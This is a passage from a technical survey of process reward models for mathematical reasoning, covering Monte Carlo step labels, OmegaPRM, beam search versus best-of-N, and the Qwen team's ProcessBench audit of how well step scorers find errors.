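| "Count the divisors below √360 and double" | Yes | 22, 20, 22, 18, 22, 20, 16, 22 | 0 | 0 |

The invalid step gets a hard label of 1 because one completion corrected the mistake by adding the missing 1s to the exponents. The last step is valid, since 360 has 12 divisors below its square root, but it gets a bad label because this completer always misses at least one of them. With a better completer, the same step would have received a good label.

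The two kinds of label also train a PRM to predict different quantities. A PRM minimizes cross-entropy by predicting the average label of steps that look alike. If p is the completer's chance of success from a step, the average soft label is p, while the average hard label with eight completions is 1 − (1 − p)⁸, the chance that at least one succeeds. The hard-label average is 0.66 for p = 0.125, 0.94 for p = 0.3 and almost exactly 1 for p = 0.9. Hard labels therefore separate hopeless steps from the rest but barely distinguish a doubtful step from a promising one.

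Sampling more completions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a valid step and an invalid one each lead to the right answer 5% of the time. Each has a 34% chance of a hard label of 1 with eight completions and an 81% chance with 32. The extra completions raise the chance of mislabeling the invalid step as much as the chance of labeling the valid one correctly, because a hard label depends only on whether any completion reaches the right answer. Soft labels converge on p, the step's true chance of leading to the right answer, but slowly. With eight completions, the standard error is still about 0.18 when p is 0.5.

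The *Math-Shepherd* team checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and N = 4, the hard labels matched the human judgements 86% of the time. Agreement fell as N rose above 4, because more wrong steps got good labels. Weaker completers also produced worse labels. The 86% figure probably overstates the accuracy of the labels used for training, because those came from a 7-billion-parameter completer and mostly concerned harder problems.

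Later checks on harder material were less favourable. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven Qwen2.5 completers with the human labels in PRM800K and found only 61% to 67% agreement. Larger completers did no better. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%. Xie and colleagues then had another model discard any completion that succeeded by explicitly correcting the step in question. For one 7-billion-parameter completer, this raised agreement from 61.0% to 68.2%, so completions that repair a wrong step account for a fair part of the error, but far from all of it.

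*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Monte Carlo labels with the expert labels in ProcessBench and found the same two kinds of error. Labels that placed the first mistake too early came mostly from questions that the completer rarely solved. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is good at repairing mistakes, labels that placed the first mistake too late were concentrated among questions that the model usually solved. Replacing a weak completer with a strong one therefore produces fewer labels that are too early but more that are too late.

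*Math-Shepherd* found no substantial difference between PRMs trained on hard and soft labels, and used hard labels because they fitted an ordinary language-model training pipeline. But in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported that their PRM correctly classified 70.1% of a small set of labelled steps after training on soft labels, compared with 63.3% after training on hard ones.

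### Choosing among 256 solutions

*Math-Shepherd* labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, roughly six times as many solutions as PRM800K contains. The completer was LLemma-7B, an open model trained on mathematical text, which generated eight completions per step. *Math-Shepherd* then sampled 256 solutions per test problem from three larger generators and scored each solution by its lowest step score (the minimum rule). The table gives the percentage of problems solved. "With votes" means weighted best-of-N.

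| Generator and test | Majority voting | ORM | ORM with votes | PRM | PRM with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B, GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| LLemma-34B, GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 89.6 | 90.9 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-67B, GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| LLaMA2-70B, MATH500 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 42.0 | 44.5 | 45.2 |
| LLemma-34B, MATH500 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 45.4 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
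| DeepSeek-67B, MATH500 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

The PRM beat the ORM in all six comparisons, which is good evidence that the labels carried useful information despite their errors, but its lead was usually small. With DeepSeek-67B as the generator, the lead was 0.7 points on GSM8K (about nine of 1,319 problems) and 1.7 points on MATH500 (eight or nine of 500). In the MATH500 comparison, an ORM combined with votes matched the PRM alone, and the PRM's lead fell to 1.1 points when both were combined with votes. The lead was clearly larger only with LLaMA2-70B on MATH500, where it was 4.1 points.

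Part of the reason may be that Monte Carlo labels and ORM labels come from the same answer check. A Monte Carlo label shows where the chance of success dropped, which helps with credit assignment, but it can't flag a faulty argument that tends to end in the right number. This limitation matters most when a PRM is used to find mistakes. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team found that PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels were much worse at locating wrong steps than one trained on human labels.

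### Step rewards in PPO

*Math-Shepherd* also trained policies with PPO, using rewards from either its PRM or its ORM. For the percentages below, each model generated only one answer per problem.

| Policy | Test | Before PPO | PPO with ORM | PPO with step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
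| Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

This was early evidence that step rewards could improve the policy itself, not just the choice among samples. The DeepMind team had seen no such benefit a year earlier, but it had used expert iteration and far fewer step labels. On MATH, Mistral-7B gained 4.4 points with step rewards and 2.7 with the ORM, so more than half of the improvement was possible without step labels. The comparison used a trained ORM rather than a direct check of the final answer, which takes almost no compute and would not reward a wrong answer for looking convincing.

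*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced another algorithm, GRPO, and used it to train a 1.3-billion-parameter policy with step rewards and with outcome rewards. It built its reward models by Math-Shepherd's method. Step rewards again gave higher accuracy. Neither experiment was designed to test whether summed step rewards encourage padding.

### OmegaPRM and the search for the first error

Labelling every step of an M-step solution takes N × M completions, most of which are unnecessary if training only needs the first mistake. Luo and colleagues at Google DeepMind reduced this number with OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to look for that mistake.

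Suppose a wrong solution has 16 steps and the first error is in step 11. The completer starts from the end of step 8 and finishes the solution eight times. At least one completion succeeds, so the search moves to the second half. None of the eight completions from the end of step 12 succeeds, so the error is in steps 9 to 12. One completion from the end of step 10 succeeds and none from the end of step 11 does, so the first error is in step 11. The search takes four tests and 32 completions, while testing all 16 steps would have taken 128 completions.

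The saving depends on the assumption, stated by Luo and colleagues, that completions succeed before the error and fail after it. If the completer repairs the mistake when it starts from step 12, the search moves on to steps 13 to 16 and can no longer find the true error. If completions fail after a valid but difficult step, the search moves to earlier steps and misses an error that comes later. Step-by-step labelling is just as vulnerable to these misjudgements, but each one spoils only one label, whereas in a binary search it sends all the later tests to the wrong steps.

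OmegaPRM also keeps the completions. They form a tree of partial solutions, and each wrong completion is a candidate for another search. To decide which to examine next, the algorithm combines a bonus for rarely visited parts of the tree with the value

Q = α^(1 − MC) · β^(length/L)

where MC is the soft label of the point where the completion began, length is its number of tokens, and α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 500. A 250-token wrong completion gets 0.87 if it began where seven of eight attempts succeed, but only 0.52 if it began where one of eight does. The search thus favours mistakes that the policy should have avoided, much as OpenAI's annotators concentrated on convincing wrong answers.

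With equal computation, Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labels from OmegaPRM and 200,000 from step-by-step labelling. This 75-fold increase overstates the gain in information, since many labels in a tree share the same opening steps, and the team trained on a random tenth of them. It then compared PRMs trained on different labels by weighted voting over 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem:

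| Labels used to train the PRM | Gemini Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None (majority voting) | 67.2% | 54.7% |
| Math-Shepherd's published labels | 67.2% | 57.4% |
| Step-by-step labels from Gemini's completions | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| PRM800K | 67.6% | 57.2% |
| OmegaPRM | 69.4% | 58.2% |

Luo and colleagues present the Gemini result as a rise from 51% to 69.4%, but voting alone accounts for 16 of those 18 points. OmegaPRM added 2.2 points, or 11 problems, and the other label sets added almost nothing for Gemini.

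### Whose chance of success?

Xie and colleagues object to Monte Carlo labels mainly because the labels depend on the completer. A PRM trained on them learns to predict how well the completer would do, and it gets no information about which policy it is scoring.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the resulting error into two parts. Let r be the PRM's score for a partial solution, q₁ the completer's true chance of success from there, and q₂ that of the policy in use. Then

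r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Suppose the completer would succeed 80% of the time and the policy in use would succeed 30% of the time. If the PRM gives a score of 0.85, the total error is 0.55. Better training could remove 0.05 of that error, but the other 0.50 would remain even if the PRM had learned its labels perfectly. Qiao and colleagues tested a PRM on a weaker policy, using problems that combine text and images, and found that the PRM's scores were too high on average for both familiar and new kinds of problem.

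Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found the same overestimates of success in several PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's. For the strongest PRM, the average gap between predicted and measured success on MATH500 was 0.28 with a small Llama model and 0.10 with a larger Qwen model. The gap was larger on AIME problems for five of the six policies they tested. They point out that inflated scores don't harm best-of-N if the solutions are still ranked correctly. But a change of policy can also change which step is better. Suppose one step leads to a short but difficult integral and another to a long elementary calculation. A strong completer may do better from the first and a weak policy from the second, in which case the PRM will give the higher score to the step from which the weak policy does worse. Ding and colleagues divide each soft label by the completer's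 success rate on the whole question. This corrects for the completer's general strength but doesn't change the order of steps within a question, except by creating ties at the maximum of 1.

A PRM trained on human labels still depends partly on the policy, because it has to handle the way that policy writes solutions. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), researchers trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to score solutions from Google's PaLM 2. Even best-of-N easily exploited the PRM's errors, probably because the labelled solutions came from GPT-4. The researchers switched to Monte Carlo labels from PaLM 2 itself, which was much cheaper than hiring annotators again. Mismatch doesn't explain every failure, though. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, a PRM trained on step-by-step labels from Gemini's own completions did no better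 than voting on Gemini's solutions.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder to avoid because it changes the policy that the PRM scores. Before PPO, choosing among Mistral-7B's solutions with the *Math-Shepherd* PRM solved 37.3% of MATH500 problems, against 35.1% for majority voting. After PPO, choosing with the same PRM solved 41.1%, less than the 42.3% for majority voting, although weighting the votes by the PRM's scores still reached 43.5%. *DeepSeekMath* addressed the problem by retraining its reward model on fresh samples from the updated policy, mixed with 10% of the older data, and most of the benefit came in the first round.

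## Beam search against a step scorer, and where more search lowers accuracy

Best-of-N uses the PRM only after the policy has finished its solutions, so a solution that goes wrong in the first line takes as much computation as a good one. A PRM can also score unfinished solutions, so a search can drop weak ones early and put more computation into promising ones. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this on the 500 MATH problems with PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model. Search beat best-of-N when the compute budget was small but often did worse when it was large.

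Even best-of-N exploited their first PRM, which was trained on PRM800K. They blamed the mismatch between PaLM 2's solutions and the labelled GPT-4 solutions. They didn't test this explanation directly, but another of their results is consistent with it. After they fine-tuned PaLM 2-S* to revise its own answers, the PRM built for the original model was worse at choosing among the revised answers than an ORM trained on those answers. All the search experiments used a PRM trained on soft Monte Carlo labels from PaLM 2-S*, with 16 solutions per problem and 16 completions per step.

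### Beam search and lookahead search

Beam search has two settings. N is the number of partial solutions in each round, and M is the number of continuations the policy generates for each partial solution kept.

1. The policy writes N candidates for the first step.
2. The PRM scores them.
3. The search keeps the N/M candidates with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. The policy writes M different next steps for each survivor, which brings the number of partial solutions back to N.
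5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the solutions are complete or the search has run for 40 rounds.

With N = 16 and M = 4, the search keeps four partial solutions each round and generates four continuations of each. The policy writes N steps per round, so the search generates about as much text as N independent solutions. Snell and colleagues therefore counted each method as N generations, leaving out the PRM's computation.

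The search ends with N finished solutions and chooses an answer by weighted best-of-N, scoring each solution by its last step. In their tests, the last step's score worked better than the product or the minimum of the step scores, which they attribute to the soft Monte Carlo labels. A PRM used this way works much like an ORM, but it still chose better than an ORM trained from the same base model, and its lead grew with the number of samples. Step labels may therefore help mainly by teaching the reward model useful internal features, even when the selection rule ignores most step scores.

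Lookahead search is meant to make the step scores more accurate. Before the PRM scores a step, the policy continues the solution for up to k more steps, always choosing its most likely token. The PRM's score at the end of this preview becomes the score of the original step. If a substitution leads to a dead end two lines later, the preview can include that dead end. With N partial solutions per round, the search uses N × (k + 1) generations, so a budget of 256 generations with k = 3 allows only N = 64.

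Both methods select much more strongly than best-of-N. If each round keeps the top quarter of the possible next steps, every surviving step becomes four times as likely as before, a divergence of log 4, or 1.39 nats. Over ten steps the total could reach 13.9 nats, compared with at most 4.55 for the best of 256 complete solutions. The calculation is rough because the partial solutions in a real search share earlier steps, but it shows why a PRM's errors do more damage in beam search.

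### Results by budget and difficulty

Beam search clearly beat best-of-N when the budget was only a few generations. Its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 generations, and it often eventually did worse than best-of-N. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget.

The averages hide large differences between problems. Snell and colleagues estimated the policy's success rate on each problem from 2,048 samples, sorted the problems into fifths by that rate, and compared beam search (with M = 4) and best-of-N at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256. On the two easiest fifths, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth fifths, beam search stayed ahead of best-of-N. On the hardest fifth, no method made much progress.

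The proposed explanation for this pattern is that the PRM's judgements are already mostly right on easy problems, so stronger selection mainly amplifies its errors. On harder problems, the policy seldom writes a correct solution unaided, so the PRM's guidance helps more than its errors hurt.

Search produced some odd solutions. One problem asks how many daps equal 42 baps, given that 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. The solution reached the correct answer, 40, with a score of 0.92. It then continued with blank steps and with lines such as "And we're done!", some of which were repeated. Most of these extra lines scored about 0.9. Other searches returned solutions of only one or two steps.

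A high score for an empty line isn't necessarily a mistake if the score estimates the chance of success. Once a solution has reached the right answer, adding "And we're done!" doesn't change its chance of being right. But the selection rule doesn't favour stopping over adding another empty line. In a different solution, the policy generated a line stating that the decimal expansion of 255/512 contains no 7s. This is irrelevant and false (the number is 0.498046875), but the score only fell from 0.11 to 0.10. A PRM that judged step correctness should have rejected the line.

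The poor results of lookahead search are harder to interpret. Snell and colleagues mention two possible causes, its extra computation and its greater ability to exploit the PRM. Their comparison can't separate the two because, at a fixed budget with k = 3, lookahead search has only a quarter as many partial solutions as beam search.

### Choosing the method by difficulty

Since the best method depended on the problem, Snell and colleagues chose it separately for each difficulty group and budget. They chose using one half of the test problems and measured accuracy on the other half, then swapped the halves. With 16 generations per problem, this nearly matched the accuracy of best-of-N with 64.

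The saving doesn't count the samples used to estimate each problem's difficulty. The main version drew 2,048 samples per problem and checked them against the known answers. A second version replaced the answer check with the PRM's average score and worked about as well at small budgets, but it needed the same 2,048 samples. Including them, a problem reported as solved with 16 generations takes 2,064, about 32 times as many as the best-of-64 baseline. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest training a model to predict difficulty from the question alone. Their result is best read as an estimate of how much sampling could be saved by a difficulty predictor that uses little compute.

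The paper also compares search using a small model with a model about 14 times as large, with the same total computation for pretraining and use. The result depends on how much text the model will generate over its lifetime. If that is 16% of the amount of text used in pretraining, choosing the small model frees enough computation to use about 258 times its normal amount on each problem. If it is 22 times the pretraining text, the small model can use only about 16 times its normal amount. Search with the small model tended to do better on easy and intermediate problems when lifetime use was low. The larger model was usually better for very hard problems or heavy use.

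### How pruning loses right solutions

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a similar reversal with two open 7-billion-parameter models. They measured coverage (pass@N over the finished solutions), so the choice of a final answer doesn't affect the comparison. The table shows the percentage-point lead of PRM-guided beam search over independent sampling for DeepSeekMath 7B. MATH's difficulty levels run from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest).

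| MATH level | 1 finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

With 32 solutions, beam search was less accurate than independent sampling even though it used more computation. It drew eight candidates for every path it kept, so it generated roughly eight times as much text for the same number of finished solutions.

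Coverage and accuracy can move in opposite directions, so these figures may not contradict the earlier finding that search helps on harder problems. Solutions that survive a beam search often share their opening steps, so 32 of them may be variations on one or two approaches. Independent samples cover more approaches and are more likely to include a right answer, but a reward model still has to pick it out. The scorers were also trained on different kinds of labels. Yu and colleagues trained their PRM on Math-Shepherd's published labels, which they found noisy and incomplete, while the PaLM 2 labels came from the same policy used in the search.

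To find out where searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined runs that used a step scorer trained on answer labels to select 8 of 64 candidates per round. They counted a partial solution as valid if any of several completions reached the right answer, the same lenient test as a hard Monte Carlo label. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the policy had produced valid partial solutions, but the scorer had ranked all of them too low to keep.

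They then replaced strict ranking with a random draw that weighted each candidate by e^(score/T). At T = 10, a candidate with a score of 1 is only about 1.1 times as likely to be kept as one with a score of 0, so the draw is almost uniform. It still kept a valid partial solution more often than ranking did, by 6.1 points on MATH and 1.6 on GSM8K, probably because the highest-scoring candidates resemble one another, so a single scoring error can fill the beam with invalid candidates.

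### Theory of search with an imperfect scorer

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) explains the decline much as Yano and colleagues did for best-of-N, by the rising top score among the wrong candidates. If errors in the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a textbook approximation puts the largest of k errors at about σ√(2 log k). This catches up with a true quality gap of Δ at around

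k = exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

If Δ equals σ, the limit is below k = 2, so any search is too wide. If Δ is twice σ, the limit is about 7. The useful width grows very quickly as scores improve, so the paper recommends improving the scorer before widening the beam. Its experiments covered three model families and ten kinds of reasoning task. Scoring by perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the policy assigns to its own text, gave no benefit at any width, while PRM scores gave gains up to a width of 4.

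Small scoring errors can also accumulate over the length of a solution. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simple example. A policy writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and the goal is to sample evenly from the strings without a *c*. Suppose the scorer is exact except that it overrates strings ending in *a* by 10%. Sampling each letter in proportion to its score then gives *a* with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. In a string of 100 letters, this shifts the expected number of *a*'s by about half a standard deviation. In a string of 10,000, the shift is almost five standard deviations, so the sampled distribution barely overlaps the intended one. The error reduces the variety of the samples, although every string is still correct.

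In the second example, the scores are right but arrive one step late. They can't help choose the current step, so step-by-step sampling does no better than the policy alone. But a late score shows whether the previous step was good, which would be useful if the search could go back.

Their algorithm, VGB, makes this possible. At each point it either adds a step or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a step is the policy's probability of writing it times the score of the longer solution, and the weight for deleting is the current score. If the scores are exact, the weights for all the possible additions sum to the current score, so the algorithm is equally likely to add or delete a step. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the final reward is known exactly and every other score is within a constant factor of the truth, VGB samples from the right distribution to any desired precision,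 however long the solution. The computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps, or with the square after a refinement. They tested VGB on artificial tasks, strings of balanced brackets and short Python test cases, so its value for mathematics remains unproven. They also show that ordinary beam search can fail even with exact success estimates.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, study a version in which the policy's own probabilities guide the pruning and a reward model only chooses among the finished solutions. They construct cases where each correct token has probability 1/C and up to C²/16 samples per partial solution still leave at least an even chance of losing the right answer. For C = 100, that is 625 samples. The search fails because unlikely tokens are sampled by chance and displace the right one. Discarding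 tokens that appear too rarely reduces the number of samples needed to nearly C. By contrast, the corresponding guarantees for best-of-N can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the solution. However, the result for discarding rare tokens relies on a restrictive assumption, which implies that the right token is always the policy's most likely choice, so taking the most likely token each time would also work.

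### How often to score

Beam search normally scores after every line or paragraph, but a line break is an arbitrary place to judge an argument. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, found that over half of the score changes across two steps were smaller than 1% of the score range. Their algorithm, VG-Search, scores only every g steps. After each selection, the policy extends every selected partial solution by g − 1 steps without scoring, then writes several alternatives for the next step. VG-Search is ordinary beam search when g = 1 and best-of-N when g is the length of the whole solution.

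Longer intervals between scores save generation as well as scoring, because the policy generates alternatives less often. With four alternatives per survivor, the search generates four steps for each step of the final path when g = 1, and (3 − 1 + 4)/3 = 2 when g = 3. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B with g = 3 reached about 88% accuracy using a quarter of the computation that beam search needed for 87.5%. A weaker policy, Llama-3.2-3B, did best with a score after every step.

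Chen and colleagues then used 250 separate problems to choose g for each difficulty level and budget. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. Diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) splits the budget among independent searches so that they can't all converge on the same opening.

| Generations | Best-of-N | Beam search | DVTS | VG-Search | VG-Search computation relative to beam search |
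|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 89.2% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 128 | 87.4% | 89.3% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 256 | 87.2% | 88.8% | 89.5% | 90.4% | 59% |

The reported gain of up to 3.1 points over beam search comes from the smallest of these budgets, and the gain of up to 3.6 points over best-of-N comes from a version that chose g on the test problems. The lead over DVTS is between two and five problems out of 500. The saving in computation is therefore the stronger result. The accuracies also show how much policies had improved since PaLM 2-S*. By 2025, a small open model could solve most of the problems that every search method had failed to solve a year earlier.

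The evidence on when to score more often is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that harder MATH problems needed more frequent scoring, but on the much harder AIME problems, less frequent scoring often worked better at medium and high budgets. They also found that larger budgets called for less frequent scoring. In *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026) predict the opposite, that frequent scoring should work better above some budget. Their method estimates a problem's difficulty and sets the scoring frequency to match. It solved 78.5% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 76.1% for beam search.

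The paper's figures only partly support the theory. With 32 candidates, PRM-guided beam search scored 63.1% on hard problems, compared with 55.4% for best-of-N with an ORM. On easy problems it scored lower, 87.4% compared with 89.7%, although the paper's text describes the PRM as better on both. The theorem also defines difficulty as the chance that a single solution is correct, so a higher value means an easier problem, but the discussion treats a higher value as a harder one. The results still show the same split between easy and hard problems as the PaLM 2 experiments.

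Within the range tested, adding candidates doesn't always make beam search worse. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a language model scored partial responses to open-ended questions from 0 to 100, and increasing the number of candidates per step from 4 to 20 improved the results in every setting. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of science questions, though, the search did worse than writing a single response directly. Twenty candidates is far below the budgets at which beam search fell behind on MATH.

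### Softer selection and penalties for unfamiliar outputs

Step scores can also guide the revision of complete solutions, which avoids pruning them halfway. The method starts with a group of finished solutions, copies those with high PRM scores and drops those with low ones. A language model then rewrites each solution. A rewrite with a higher score always replaces the original, and one with a lower score replaces it with probability

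(new score / old score)^(1/T)

With T = 1, a rewrite scored 0.4 has a 50% chance of replacing a solution scored 0.8. With T = 0.5, the chance is 25%. A limit on the number of copies prevents one high-scoring solution from dominating the group. These rules keep more alternatives than strict ranking does, but they still depend on the PRM. If a wrong solution scores 0.9 and a correct rewrite scores 0.3, the rewrite has a one-in-three chance of replacing it with T = 1.

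Another approach changes the scores themselves. Reward models are least reliable on outputs unlike their training data, and selecting from a larger sample is more likely to turn up such outputs. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity in best-of-N. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the policy. On an unusual response its predictions are poor, and the size of the error becomes the penalty:

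penalised score = reward − λ · (prediction error)²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a reward model that scores whole responses, so they don't test the penalty on step scores. On GSM8K, plain best-of-N peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 samples.

Much of this benefit came from choosing typical responses. Ignoring the reward and picking the response with the smallest prediction error gave 80.3% accuracy on GSM8K with 512 samples, almost as good as using both terms. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the error alone gave 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the combination and 1.7% for the reward alone, so including the reward evidently lowered accuracy there. Preferring typical responses works when the policy's usual answer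 is right. On a problem that the policy solves once in a hundred attempts, the right solution may be unusual, and the penalty could lower its score.

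## The Qwen audit: step scorers that pick right answers but miss wrong steps

Best-of-N and beam search tests measure a PRM by the answers it helps select, so they don't show whether it can find a mistake. In January 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team published *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, which tested PRMs on both selecting answers and finding mistakes. The two tests ranked the PRMs differently.

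### Finding the first wrong step

The team tested error-finding with ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues, also at Qwen, had released a month earlier. Each of its 3,400 cases is a problem with a solution divided into steps. The task is to identify the first wrong step or conclude that every step is right. One problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but its third step uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. The correct response is the third step. Later steps don't count, because they may apply valid rules to a wrong number, and it is debatable whether to call such steps right.

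The benchmark has 400 cases from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two consist largely of olympiad-level problems. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions, and half of the solutions have right answers. Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same verdict. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mainly because the experts couldn't agree, so the benchmark may under-represent the subtlest mistakes.

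For each of the four sets, the score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the model locates the first error exactly, and b is the share of sound solutions that it accepts in full. The headline figure is the plain average of the four F1 scores. A PRM that accepts everything has b = 100% and a = 0, and scores 0. One of the PRMs below located 4% of the errors in Omni-MATH and accepted 95% of the sound solutions. Its F1 there was 7.7, whereas an ordinary average of the two rates would have been 49.5.

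### Four sets of labels and two rankings

The Qwen team first applied Math-Shepherd's method to about 500,000 problems, with six to eight solutions per problem and eight completions per step. The resulting PRMs chose answers no better than majority voting and were much worse at locating errors than a PRM trained on PRM800K. To find out why, the team trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on four different sets of labels. Two sets were Monte Carlo labels, one published with Math-Shepherd and one made by the team. For the third, a general language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged every step of the solutions in the team's Monte Carlo set. The fourth was PRM800K, which has human labels.

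In the best-of-8 test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated the solutions, and each solution's score was the product of its step scores. The table gives average accuracy over seven sets of mathematics and science problems.

| Labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 | Omni-MATH errors located | Omni-MATH sound solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 4.0% | 95.0% |
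| Qwen's Monte Carlo labels | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |

Majority voting got 66.2%, so all four PRMs were worse than having no reward model.

The cleanest comparison is between Qwen's Monte Carlo labels and the judge's, because both cover the same solutions. The PRM trained on the judge's labels was 0.6 points worse at choosing answers but 6.4 points better on ProcessBench. PRM800K has different problems and solutions from the other training sets, as well as different labels. The PRM trained on it was the best on both olympiad-level test sets, although PRM800K contains only MATH problems.

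On GSM8K, however, Qwen's Monte Carlo labels gave a higher F1 (74.0) than human labels (68.2) or the judge's labels (60.9). This makes sense because GSM8K's problems are easy, and completers fail after sound steps mostly on hard ones. On the harder Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the Monte Carlo labels rejected almost half of the sound solutions and located only 12.1% of the errors.

The best-of-8 ranking is much less reliable than the ProcessBench ranking. Only 1.6 points separate the best PRM from the worst, and about two-thirds of the lead that Qwen's Monte Carlo labels have over human labels comes from one of the seven sets, Minerva Math (41.9% against 37.1%). The safer conclusion is that best-of-8 hardly distinguishes these PRMs, rather than that it prefers the wrong ones.

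### Right answers with wrong steps

The Qwen team attributes the disagreement to solutions in which the policy reaches the right answer through wrong steps, which best-of-N counts as successes. Annotators who read right-answer solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct found more of these cases on harder problems.

Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to an olympiad problem. Two reach the right answer but rely on a false lemma, and the other six contain mistakes and end in wrong answers. A PRM that detects every mistake gives all eight a low score, so its choice is close to random and has about a one-in-four chance of being marked correct. A PRM that misses the false lemma but gives high scores to plausible answers will do much better. On problems like this, making a PRM better at finding errors can lower its best-of-N accuracy.

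ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. The Qwen team measured how often each PRM identified the wrong step, then averaged the rates across the four problem sets. That average gives the seven GSM8K cases as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH, so the last column pools all 521 cases instead.

| PRM | Average of the four sets | All 521 cases |
|---|---|---|
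| Qwen base model, Math-Shepherd labels | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| Math-Shepherd's own PRM | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| Qwen base model, PRM800K labels | 38.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.9% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 58.1% | 65.6% |

The last two are the PRMs the team released with the paper. All the others it tested averaged below 50%, although Skywork's PRM caught four of the seven GSM8K cases and the PRM800K model caught exactly half of the MATH cases.

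For the PRMs trained on Monte Carlo, judge and human labels, the ranking on these cases was the reverse of the best-of-8 ranking, which fits the explanation. But a PRM can choose answers well without overlooking bad reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught far more of these errors than any earlier PRM and also had a higher best-of-8 average, 67.6%. Detecting errors lowers a PRM's selection accuracy when a flawed solution reaches the right answer, but it also helps the PRM reject solutions with wrong answers.

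### PRMs that act as outcome scorers

The team also checked where each PRM put its lowest score. The lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions for Math-Shepherd's PRM, Skywork-PRM-7B and both versions of EurusPRM. In a seven-step solution, it would fall there by chance 14% of the time. The final step typically contains the answer, and the lowest score has the most influence whether step scores are combined by taking their product or their minimum. These PRMs were therefore ranking many solutions by their answers, much as an ORM does. Qwen's released PRMs put their lowest score on the final step far less often.

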